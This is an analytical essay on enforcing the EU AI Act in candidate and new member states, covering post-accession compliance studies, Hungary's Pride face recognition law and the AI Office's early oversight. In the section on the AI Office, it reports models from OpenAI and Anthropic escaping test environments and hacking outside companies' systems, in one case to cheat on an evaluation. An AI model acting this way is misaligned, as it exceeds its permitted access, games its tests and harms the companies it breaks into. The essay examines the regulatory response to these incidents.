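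The European Commission also has a similar role in enforcing competition law and the AI Act. It takes the largest competition cases itself, and a national authority in the EU cannot pursue a case once the Commission has opened one on the same conduct. The AI Act leaves enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models to the Commission alone. Companies can challenge the Commission's fines in both fields before the same courts in Luxembourg.

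The European Commission's competition record suggests that enforcement is hard even for the strongest authority available. The Android case took more than three years from formal opening to fine, and a developer may replace an AI model several times during a case that long. EU judges also annulled the Commission's fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm in 2022 and its €1.49 billion fine over Google's AdSense advertising business in 2024.

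AI rules differ from competition law in some ways, and most of the differences make AI rules harder for a candidate country to apply. In competition law, national authorities inside the EU also bring large cases. France's authority, for example, fined Google €220 million in 2021 over advertising technology. A Serbian or Albanian competition official can therefore learn from French colleagues who have done the same job with national powers, but an official responsible for general-purpose AI models has no such colleagues to learn from.

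Evidence is also harder to get. Turkey could read contracts that local phone sellers had signed, but no contract signed in Turkey or Montenegro would show how a developer tested its model for dangerous capabilities. Rivals and business customers can still help. The AI Act lets firms that build on a model complain to the AI Office if they think its provider has broken the rules, and a candidate country could give its own firms the same right. Those firms would know about missing documentation, but probably not about badly run safety tests.

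Google could write different contracts for phones sold in France and Turkey at little cost, but retraining an AI model for a single region is expensive. A developer that fixes a fault in its model for the Commission may well ship the same fix everywhere, which could help candidates such as Albania even without an authority of their own. However, settings around the model, such as filters and user notices, are as easy to vary by country as phone contracts.

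Candidates face the same gap in supervision with the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms and is enforced only by the Commission. In 2025 the Commission told Serbia to align with that law too. If Serbia's parliament copies it before accession, it will have to decide which Serbian authority is to supervise Google and Apple, and whether to give that authority any duties.

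## What happens to enforcement when the EU's leverage ends?

When a country joins, the EU loses its strongest means of pressure, because it can no longer refuse membership. The external incentives model, which treats accession as a bargain, therefore predicts that new members will comply less. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004, along with Cyprus and Malta, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. The prediction has mostly failed for ordinary EU law, but it came true for the courts and other independent institutions of Hungary and Poland, where the EU's remaining penalties were weak or slow.

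### Infringement cases after 2004

The Commission can open an infringement case against any member state that breaks EU law. It first sends a letter and then a reasoned opinion, a formal demand to comply. If the government still refuses, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice.

*After conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2008) compared new and old member states' infringements of EU law in the first four years after the 2004 enlargement. Virtually all the new members had a better record than virtually all the old ones.

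This might have been a delayed effect of the pressure before accession. Governments had passed a large body of EU law to join, and repealing it would have taken effort, so a decline might show up only in newer laws. A safeguard clause in the accession treaty also allowed the Commission, until May 2007, to take "appropriate measures" against a new member that seriously disrupted the internal market. Fear of this might have kept governments compliant for three years.

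Sedelmeier (2009), in *Post-Accession Compliance in the Enlarged European Union*, tested both ideas on the Commission's decisions from 2005 to 2009. Directives with a deadline after accession made up 48% of infringements in each group, the eight formerly communist countries and the fifteen older members. The new members were therefore no worse at passing the laws that were due after they joined.

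The end of the safeguard clause made little difference either. From 2007 to 2009, the eight countries received on average 79% as many reasoned opinions a year as in 2005 and 2006. The figure for the older members was 58%. Among the eight, Poland got worse, at 138%. Sedelmeier concluded that the clause could not explain the good record. The eight improved less than the older members, which leaves room for a small effect, but if fear of the clause had been the main reason governments complied, cases should have risen once it lapsed.

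Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, used over 12,000 cases that reached a reasoned opinion between 1978 and 2012, and further data up to 2015. They compared each group of new members with the median older member over the group's first ten years of membership, which accounts for the growing volume of EU law. The countries that joined in 1973, 1995 and the 2000s complied better than the older members. Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s, complied much worse.

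The southern and eastern newcomers were both poor, with weak administrations, but the EU had set detailed conditions before joining only for the eastern countries. Börzel and Sedelmeier suggest that these conditions left behind ministries skilled at writing EU law and politicians who saw compliance as the mark of a good member. Their statistics support this only moderately. The effect of conditions was not significant in one of three models, and the test cannot separate that effect from anything else specific to the eastern enlargement.

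Infringement counts may also make a country look better than it is if few people there complain. The Commission can easily see that a government has missed a deadline, but it relies heavily on complaints from citizens, firms and campaign groups to learn whether anyone applies a law.

### Laws passed on time and then ignored

In *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?*, Falkner and Treib (2007) looked for what the counts might miss. In 2005 and 2006 their team interviewed officials and held focus groups in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia about three directives, one on working time and two on equal treatment at work. The four countries had written the directives into national law considerably better than the older members. But in practice, hospital staff worked far beyond the legal limit, employers avoided hiring young women who might become pregnant, and gay workers hid their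 orientation for fear of discrimination.

Falkner and Treib blamed weak enforcement:

- Employees rarely sued, because they did not know their rights or feared losing their jobs.
- Trade unions were too weak to help. They organised 17% of employees in Hungary, against around 80% in Denmark and Sweden.
- A first court ruling in a labour case could take up to three years in the Czech Republic.
- Labour inspectors often had a technical background and concentrated on workplace safety and undeclared work.
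- The new equality bodies had little money and few people had heard of them. The Czech Republic had not yet set up a proper one.

They called this a "world of dead letters" and included Ireland and Italy in it. They found no sign that governments were retaliating for the pressure of the accession years, since the same failings undermined purely national law. *Compliance in the Enlarged European Union* (Falkner and Treib, 2008, with contributions from Elisabeth Holzleithner and others) covers the same field, social policy, at greater length.

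Three workplace directives are a narrow basis for judging whole countries. Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2016), in *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe*, covered 27 member states and four policy areas. They used evaluations the Commission had ordered from outside experts to calculate the share of each directive's provisions that a country had complied with. They assessed the wording of national law for 65 directives and practical application for 24.

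The eastern members were clearly faster. With other factors held constant, the odds that the Commission would pursue a western member for lateness were about four times as high as for an eastern one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how correct their laws were or how well they applied them, except that western members applied social policy directives better. That gap disappeared after controlling for the effectiveness of each country's administration. Of the 24 directives with practical data, 14 concerned justice and home affairs and only three concerned the environment, so the finding of similar application is much firmer for justice and home affairs than for the environment.

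| What the researchers measured | Eastern members compared with older ones | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of passing directives | Faster | Zhelyazkova and colleagues |
| Infringement cases | Fewer, except in Poland | Börzel and Sedelmeier |
| Correctness of national law | About the same | Zhelyazkova and colleagues |
| Application, four policy areas | About the same, but worse in social policy | Zhelyazkova and colleagues |
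| Application, three workplace directives | Poor, but similar to Ireland and Italy | Falkner and Treib |

The studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest, because the studies measure different stages of compliance. A small team of ministry lawyers can write a directive into national law, and the accession talks had trained such teams and checked their work. Applying the law requires, across the whole country, inspectors, judges and citizens who know their rights, and developing these takes much longer.

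The AI Act is a regulation, so a new member has nothing to transpose into national law, and the skill at transposition that made the eastern members look good will matter little. The two equality directives are the closest match to the Act's rules on hiring software. A job applicant rejected by a biased program is even worse off than the Czech or Slovak employees were, because one rejection letter gives no hint of bias.

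In *The new member states of the EU in the aftermath of enlargement*, Dimitrova (2010) offers a theory of what happens to imported EU rules, supported by examples rather than a sample of cases. Candidate countries adopted the rules quickly and with little debate. After accession, politicians, officials and well-connected business people renegotiate them. They may reverse a rule, let it become established, or keep it as an "empty shell" to show outsiders while they follow their own informal rules.

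The outcome depends partly on the kind of rule. The Commission may sue a government that repeals part of the acquis, so opponents of such a rule will usually ignore it rather than repeal it. Rules that the EU demanded only as a condition of entry, such as an independent civil service, are easy to reverse. Slovakia and Poland both abolished their new civil service authorities after joining.

By this reasoning, a new member is unlikely to abolish its AI authority but may well neglect it. Dimitrova suggests that a practical sign of a rule taking root is that officials write the secondary legislation, plans and manuals needed to apply it.

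### Hungary and Poland

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. It then put its own people in charge of bodies meant to check the government, including the Constitutional Court and the media regulator. The government also cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. The Commission had no detailed EU law on judicial independence to rely on, so it sued for age discrimination and won in November 2012. Hungary changed the law, but most of the judges did not get their old positions back.

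A smaller case, but one closer to AI, concerns data protection in Hungary. At the start of 2012 the country replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority, which ended András Jóri's six-year term more than two years early, although EU law already required such supervisors to be independent. The Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in April 2014, a few months before Jóri's term would have ended.

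Cases like these barely show up in infringement counts. Börzel and Sedelmeier place Hungary in the middle of the eastern members on that measure. They argue that such governments can exploit the EU's difficulty in punishing attacks on democracy while otherwise following EU law to enjoy the benefits of membership.

After taking power in Poland in 2015, the Law and Justice party put its own choices on the Constitutional Tribunal, gave parliament control over the council that nominates judges, and set up a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges for their rulings. Article 7 of the EU treaty lets the other members suspend a country's voting rights, but first they must all agree that it has committed a serious and persistent breach. The EU opened this procedure against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to protect the other, and neither country lost its voting rights.

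Court orders worked better when they came quickly. In October 2018 the EU Court of Justice told Poland to stop forcing Supreme Court judges into early retirement, months after the law took effect, and the judges went back to work. Three years later it imposed a fine of €1 million a day for as long as the disciplinary chamber kept operating. The government let the fines reach hundreds of millions of euros, which the Commission deducted from Poland's EU funds. In 2022 the government replaced the chamber with another that critics considered little better.

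The EU also withheld much larger sums. Poland could not receive about €35 billion of pandemic recovery money until it met conditions on its courts. Voters replaced the government in October 2023, and within months the Commission opened access to as much as €137 billion based on the new government's plans. The president then blocked key court reforms.

In December 2022, the member states suspended €6.3 billion in EU funds for Hungary, and the Commission held back more under other rules. Hungary passed a law strengthening its judges' self-government in May 2023. In December 2023, the Commission released about €10.2 billion, the day before a summit at which Orbán could have vetoed accession talks with Ukraine. The rest stayed frozen, and about €1 billion of it expired at the end of 2024.

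Freezing EU funds therefore led to some legislation but did not persuade either government to give up control of the courts. In terms of the incentive model, complying meant risking the loss of power, and no fine could outweigh that risk. The freeze may still have worked indirectly, since Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026 after campaigning on a promise to bring the EU funds home.

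### Bulgaria and Romania under special monitoring

The EU had doubts about courts and corruption in Bulgaria and Romania when they joined in January 2007, so it created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism. Under it, the Commission reported once or twice a year on the two countries' progress against a list of benchmarks. The mechanism carried no penalty. The Commission froze several hundred million euros of aid to Bulgaria in 2008, but it did so under its ordinary rules against the misuse of funds.

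Other governments also penalized both countries by keeping them out of the Schengen area, where people travel without passport checks. This gave the reports more weight, but the conditions for entry kept changing. Both countries had met the technical requirements by 2011, yet in 2022 Austria was still blocking them, by then over migration. They became full members only in 2025.

Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors won convictions of senior politicians, including the former prime minister Adrian Năstase in 2012. When the government tried to decriminalise some abuses of office in 2017, hundreds of thousands of people protested and it backed down. The Commission's reports gave the protesters a standard to cite, but the pressure came from the protests. The Commission closed the mechanism in September 2023, almost 17 years after it began, with corruption still a serious problem in both countries.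 The mechanism had kept corruption on the agenda throughout, which is more than the infringement procedure could have done, since little EU law covered these matters.

### Georgia, a candidate that turned away

The EU can also lose its leverage before accession if a government stops wanting the reward. Georgia became a candidate in December 2023. The following spring its parliament passed a law that required foreign-funded media and campaign groups to register as serving the interests of a foreign power, despite EU warnings that this would stop the country's progress towards membership. In November 2024 the prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, announced that Georgia would not seek to open accession talks before the end of 2028 and would refuse EU budget grants until then.

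The EU froze aid and suspended visa-free travel for Georgian diplomats and officials, but the government did not change course. Meeting the EU's demands would have meant tolerating free media and well-funded critics. These threatened the government's hold on power, which it valued more than membership.

Georgia also weakened a law after receiving the reward for passing it. It adopted an anti-discrimination law in 2014 as part of its effort to win visa-free travel, which began in 2017. In 2025 parliament removed gender identity from the law's protected characteristics. Parliament had already abolished a supervisory body, the State Inspector's Service, in December 2021, shortly before Georgia applied for EU membership. The service oversaw data protection and investigated abuse by police, and parliament split its work between two new agencies.

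Hungary removed its data protection commissioner as an EU member, and the Court of Justice ruled against it two years later. Georgia, which is not a member, also removed its inspector, but the Court has no jurisdiction there. An AI authority in a candidate country would have no more protection than the Georgian inspector had.

### Face recognition at Budapest Pride

Hungary was also an early test of the AI Act against a government that wanted to break it. In February 2025, Orbán said Budapest's annual Pride march should not take place. Members of the governing majority submitted a bill on 17 March, and parliament passed it within a day (Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Legislative bullying of protesters*, 2025). It banned assemblies that break the country's "child protection" law, which restricts the portrayal of homosexuality. A constitutional amendment to support the ban followed (CMS, *Hungary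 amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*).

Under the new rules, people who joined a banned march faced fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Police had operated a face recognition system for years. Amendments that took effect on 15 April 2025 let them use it to identify marchers and people who had committed other minor offences, such as jaywalking.

The AI Act's ban on live face recognition by police had applied since 2 February. Article 5 calls the technology "real-time remote biometric identification", meaning software that identifies people at a distance as events happen. Police may use it only to look for victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes, which do not include marching in a banned parade. A judge or independent authority must approve each use beforehand,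 except in urgent cases, when approval can follow within a day.

The legal dispute was over whether the police would be using "real-time" facial recognition. If police film a march and search the footage days later, the Act treats the system as high-risk but does not ban it. Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported that the rules on such later searches would apply only from August, and the 2026 amendments have since postponed them to December 2027. A Commission spokesperson said the legality of the Hungarian plan would depend on whether police used real-time or later searches, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped to write the Act, thought the plan clearly fell under the ban.

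Rights groups argued that the distinction would not exempt Hungary from the ban. ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) gives the position of four organisations, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union. They argued that the Act counts short delays as real-time so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes, and that the Hungarian law had no safeguard to keep searches outside that window. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* warned that even the prospect of near real-time identification would deter people from marching. The groups' reading of the statute seems right to me, but proving a breach would have required evidence of how police ran the system.

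Several bodies could in principle have acted:

- **A Hungarian supervisor.** The deadline for naming authorities was 2 August 2025, after the march, and the Act's penalties began only on the same day. Each state also decides whether its authority may fine public bodies.
- **Hungarian courts.** A marcher who received a fine could have challenged it, and the judge could have referred the question to the Court of Justice.
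- **The Commission.** It could have opened an infringement case and asked the Court for an urgent order, as it did over Poland's Supreme Court.

Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reported that rights groups had written to the Commission to ask for infringement proceedings. The Commission said it would examine the facial recognition law, but it had opened no case over face recognition when the march took place on 28 June 2025. It had already sued Hungary over the 2021 "child protection" law, but the Advocate General, who advises the Court, did not give an opinion until that month.

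A few days before the march, AlgorithmWatch (2025) noted that Budapest's city government had decided to hold it despite the ban. More than 100,000 people came, probably the largest crowd in the event's history. Police later said they would not pursue the participants, although prosecutors charged the mayor. The law failed to deter people because of local defiance rather than EU enforcement.

In April 2026, Hungarian voters removed the government behind the law before any EU court had ruled on the cameras. The new government has the two-thirds majority it needs to undo both the statute and the constitutional amendment. It is unclear whether parliament has yet withdrawn the police powers, and if it has not, a later government could use them.

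### What Montenegro's accession treaty may add

The member states want to avoid repeating this experience, and Montenegro's treaty is their first chance to write protections into a new accession. At the end of October 2026 they began to discuss whether the Commission's proposals were a "credible basis" for doing so, according to The New Union Post's *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (2026). The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026) describes the informal document in which the Commission had set out draft legal texts.

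The main proposal is a long probation for new members. On 19 November the member states' ambassadors broadly backed a ten-year period, during which a newcomer could lose its voting rights for "Orbán-style breaches", according to Euronews' *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026). Days earlier, Euronews' *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (2026) had reported that governments were considering a shorter one. The Commission also wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins, but some member states question what this would add, according to Euronews' *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU* (2026). Their doubts have some basis, since the Commission already reports every year on the rule of law in all member states, and its special reports on Bulgaria and Romania had limited effect.

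The length of the probation determines which governments it covers. The three-year safeguard clause of 2004 had lapsed by the time Orbán took power, six years after Hungary joined. A ten-year probation would have covered the first four years of his government, but none of the Law and Justice government in Poland, which took office more than eleven years after accession.

Whether anyone would use the sanction depends on how many governments have to agree. If suspending a newcomer's voting rights required unanimity among the other members, a single ally could block it, as Hungary and Poland did for each other under Article 7. A lower threshold would make the threat more believable, but it would also give larger members a way to pressure a very small one.

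Montenegro has little influence over the safeguards in its accession treaty (Euronews, *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards*, 2026), although it must still sign and ratify the treaty. Jovana Marović, a former Montenegrin minister for European affairs, argues in BiEPAG's *Fair Safeguards for Montenegro's EU Accession Treaty* (2026) that the clauses have to reassure member states without creating a prolonged second-tier membership. This is a practical concern as well as a matter of fairness, because a government that expects second-class treatment whatever it does has less reason to meet its obligations.

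These tools are meant to protect the rule of law and do not appear to cover AI supervision. An AI authority with three employees and no cases falls far short of an "Orbán-style" breach, and the EU would not suspend a country's voting rights over it. The tools could still help AI enforcement indirectly by protecting the judges who hear appeals against a regulator's decisions. They might also apply to measures like the Pride law, which combined face recognition with an attack on the right to protest.

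An internal market clause like the one in the 2004 treaty would fit AI law better, because the AI Act is internal market law. The Commission used such a clause in December 2006, days before Bulgaria joined, because the country's aviation authority could not supervise airline safety properly. Airlines with Bulgarian licences did not get full access to the EU market until supervision improved. The penalty was proportionate, and it gave Bulgarian companies a reason to want a competent regulator. If Montenegro's authority were too weak to check high-risk AI systems properly, a similar clause could stop those systems from circulating freely in the EU.

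After any such clause expired, the Commission would have to rely on ordinary infringement cases against a member that neglected its AI authority. The problem is smaller for general-purpose models, because the Commission will supervise them in Montenegro whether or not the country's government cooperates.

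## How is oversight of general-purpose models working inside the EU?

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the developers of general-purpose models. By early December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, but it had not announced any model evaluations, orders or fines. A candidate country that copies the AI Act can hardly expect its own authority to do more, since that authority would have fewer staff and oversee a far smaller market.

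### From a request for documents to a fine

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as increasing in steps. Under Article 91, the Office can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model's risks, whereas before August it could only request them.

If the AI Office is considering testing a model, it can first open a structured dialogue in which the provider explains its internal tests, its safeguards and what it does to reduce systemic risks.

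Article 92 then lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, formally alerts it to a systemic risk. The Office can appoint outside experts for the work. The provider must give access through an API, the interface that software uses to query the model, or by other technical means, and the Office can ask for the source code.

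If the AI Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it tell the provider to comply, to reduce the risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Competition law has a similar procedure, which often ends cases faster than a fine would.

The last enforcement step is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, it could exceed €9 billion. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds documents or refuses access to a model. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for such refusals, but in the Act that figure applies to misleading answers to national authorities.

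The AI Office has the right to enter premises for the AI systems it supervises, but not for models. It can interview company staff during an investigation, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. It relies on the company and its employees to tell it what happened inside a laboratory.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The Act's duties are short and general, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice that spells them out. The Code came out in July 2025 and has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for the few that make models with systemic risk.

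The safety chapter sets out in some detail how a company should organise itself. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An organisation chart can prove that a company has assigned the responsibilities, but regulators in Brussels will find it much harder to check whether those people have enough computing power or whether anyone listens to them.

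| Company | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | signed | signed | signed |
| xAI | no | no | signed |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | no | no | no |

Euronews reported in August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Meta had already refused, saying the Code holds back innovation. The European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names in April 2026. A later version has 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Eight small firms have dropped off and one has joined. None of the eight is known for building large models, so the Commission has probably tidied the list. All the large developers that signed are still on it.

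Signing the code of practice gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, but it does not exempt the company from the Act. The European Commission says signing means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that has not signed has the same duties and must prove by other means that it meets them, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. The Commission has also said that it will place more trust in signatories and that other providers can expect more requests for information, as Christoph notes. The incentive to sign is therefore modest, and it depends on the Commission actually scrutinizing non-signatories. Meta did not sign and evidently considered the consequences acceptable.

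### What the AI Office has done since August

Two incidents shaped the first months of oversight. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and then hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models broke in to cheat on the evaluation they were undergoing. Days later Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

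Both companies told the Commission before the public knew, according to officials quoted by Reuters (Foo, 2026). This is weak evidence that the Act affects behaviour. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but companies that were days away from facing fines had other reasons to contact the Commission.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, contrasts them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* with the very cooperative supervision of the year before. The AI Office now expected providers to have their documentation ready, to have appointed a representative, and to have either signed the Code or implemented its contents in another way. Providers of systemic-risk models got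 extra questions about their additional duties.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Since only 22 companies have signed any part of the Code, the office must also have written to several that have not. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). The questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients.

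Christoph had argued in May that the Office should send such requests early and widely, because waiting for something to go wrong would show companies that it only reacts. The Office did fairly well by that standard, sending a broad round of questions three weeks after its powers began.

The Commission sharpened its public language in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

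In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. It did so after the AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

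If those answers are also insufficient, the legal condition for an evaluation is met, and the Commission could use Article 92 for the first time in these two cases. Until now, access to models has been voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had not yet done the same for Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried European officials. Regnier said then that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos once the Commission's powers began, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission has not announced a formal demand for access to any model since.

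The EU can also regulate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported that on 31 August the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law. Fines can reach 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for models. The Digital Services Act covers the service and its effects on users, such as illegal content, but not how a company trains or tests a model.

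### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The New York Times* therefore called the Hugging Face hack a murky area for enforcement (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

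There are good arguments on the other side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although the drafters were probably thinking of planned trials with users, not a break-in. The Act also imposes some duties before release. For example, a provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. And if a model was already on sale when it escaped, the duties to secure it and reduce its risks applied. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship.

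The Commission seems to have chosen its November questions with this problem in mind. It asked what the companies have changed since the incidents, so the questions concern the models they sell now, which the Act clearly covers. This approach can achieve a lot, but the Commission could hardly fine a company for the escape itself without first winning the argument about testing in court. A candidate country that copies the Act word for word would face the same uncertainty.

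### Staff, money and expertise

The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff at the end of July, according to Stan. McNeil reports that the Commission announced another 38 people for the AI Office that week. In late September, *The New York Times* put the AI safety unit at about 40. The new staff may be working in other parts of the Office, or many of them may not have arrived yet. The unit that has to question OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek is less than a third the size of Serbia's office for data protection and access to information.

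Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger AI rules, has recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 amendments have since added systems such as ChatGPT to the Office's work without committing any money, so the Office's size depends on the EU's yearly budget.

The AI Office buys some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, and the European Commission says one part is for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Scientific Panel has 60 members and first met only around the time the powers began. It could matter a good deal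 because its alerts can trigger evaluations, but its members advise the Office alongside other jobs.

These arrangements are probably enough to read documents critically and commission a few evaluations a year, but they are not enough to repeat the tests that each large developer runs on each new model, and developers now release several models a year.

### Who checks what the companies declare?

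In November 2026 three AI policy groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, whose newsletter belongs to the Future of Life Institute, another campaigner for strict AI rules, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their main complaint is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on the computing power used in training and on evaluation results.

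The Act leaves much of the assessment to providers. A provider counts the computing operations used in training to decide whether it has a systemic-risk model. It then chooses and runs most of its safety tests, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and writes the report that the AI Office reads. The AI Office could check some of this independently through an Article 92 evaluation, but access to the finished model would not show whether the provider ran its tests properly or whether the test environment could contain the model.

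A large fine does little to deter false statements that are unlikely to be discovered. If a developer sees a 5% chance that the AI Office will find a false statement, and expects the maximum fine if it does, its expected cost is 0.15% of turnover. Delaying a major release could easily cost more. Developers also care about their reputations and the lawsuits that a proven lie would bring, so the real deterrent is larger. Even so, better detection would strengthen it faster than bigger fines would.

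The Commission does not appear to have answered the letter directly. Its general position is in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". In these informal talks, held since 2025, the AI Office and providers discuss how the providers assess and reduce risks. The office planned to intensify the talks after August and to use its formal powers only where the talks are not sufficient.

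This approach has some advantages. Engineers tend to explain more in a conversation than lawyers do in a written reply, and a small unit cannot handle many court cases at once. The AI Office's restraint so far is also normal for the Commission, and by that standard four months without a fine under the AI Act is no sign of failure. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023, four months after the duties began, and took another two years to fine the company €120 million.

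But dialogue does not answer the critics' objection, because the company is still describing itself. The critics include not only outside groups but also Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, who said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The AI Office has opened other sources of information that could help more. Employees of a developer can report breaches through a confidential whistleblower tool. Firms that build on a model can now complain about its provider through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). For a unit of 40 people, a report from an employee who knows that colleagues skipped a test is more useful than another hundred pages of documentation. The Commission has not said how many reports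 it has received.

### Member states without an authority

EU member states have been slow to set up the national authorities that supervise most AI systems. By 2 August 2025, each had to name a market surveillance authority, a single point of contact, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their plans, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had not announced a choice or had not put it into law.

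In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of contact points had eight entries for 27 member states, seven months after the deadline. The count may slightly understate progress, because a government can choose an authority without reporting a contact point. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, reported that the authorities already chosen had different structures and too few staff, and that officials saw no quick way to coordinate them.

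No newer count on the same basis seems to be public. However, on 3 August 2026, a year and a day after the deadline, the Commission was still reminding member states to designate their authorities and give them adequate resources.

The Commission could have opened infringement cases instead of only reminding member states. In May 2025 it took Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the Court of Justice for failing to name or properly empower their supervisors under the Digital Services Act, 15 months after that law's deadline. Sixteen months have now passed since the AI Act's deadline, and the Commission does not appear to have announced any infringement case over it. The postponement of the high-risk rules may have made this less urgent. But the bans and transparency duties already apply, and in a country without a working authority nobody enforces them against a local company unless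 the AI Office supervises the company's system itself.

This is awkward for the Commission in the accession talks. It can ask Albania or Moldova to set up an AI authority, but their negotiators can reply that several member states missed the legal deadline for doing so by more than a year without penalty.

### What a country gains on the day it joins

The biggest change on accession day is that the Commission becomes the supervisor of general-purpose models in the new member state, whose government does not have to hire any evaluators. If the Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, the developer has to withdraw it there as well. Before accession, the order would not have applied there. A country such as Albania, which is copying these powers into its own law, could leave the hardest part of supervision to the AI Office after joining.

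The new member's authority can also ask the AI Office to act on a suspected breach, and its government gets a seat on the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work under the Act. At the Board's meeting on 18 November, member states compared their experience with market surveillance and banned practices. The new member's companies can use the complaints channel for firms that build on a model, though a Serbian or Albanian company that already sells an AI product in the EU can probably do so before accession.

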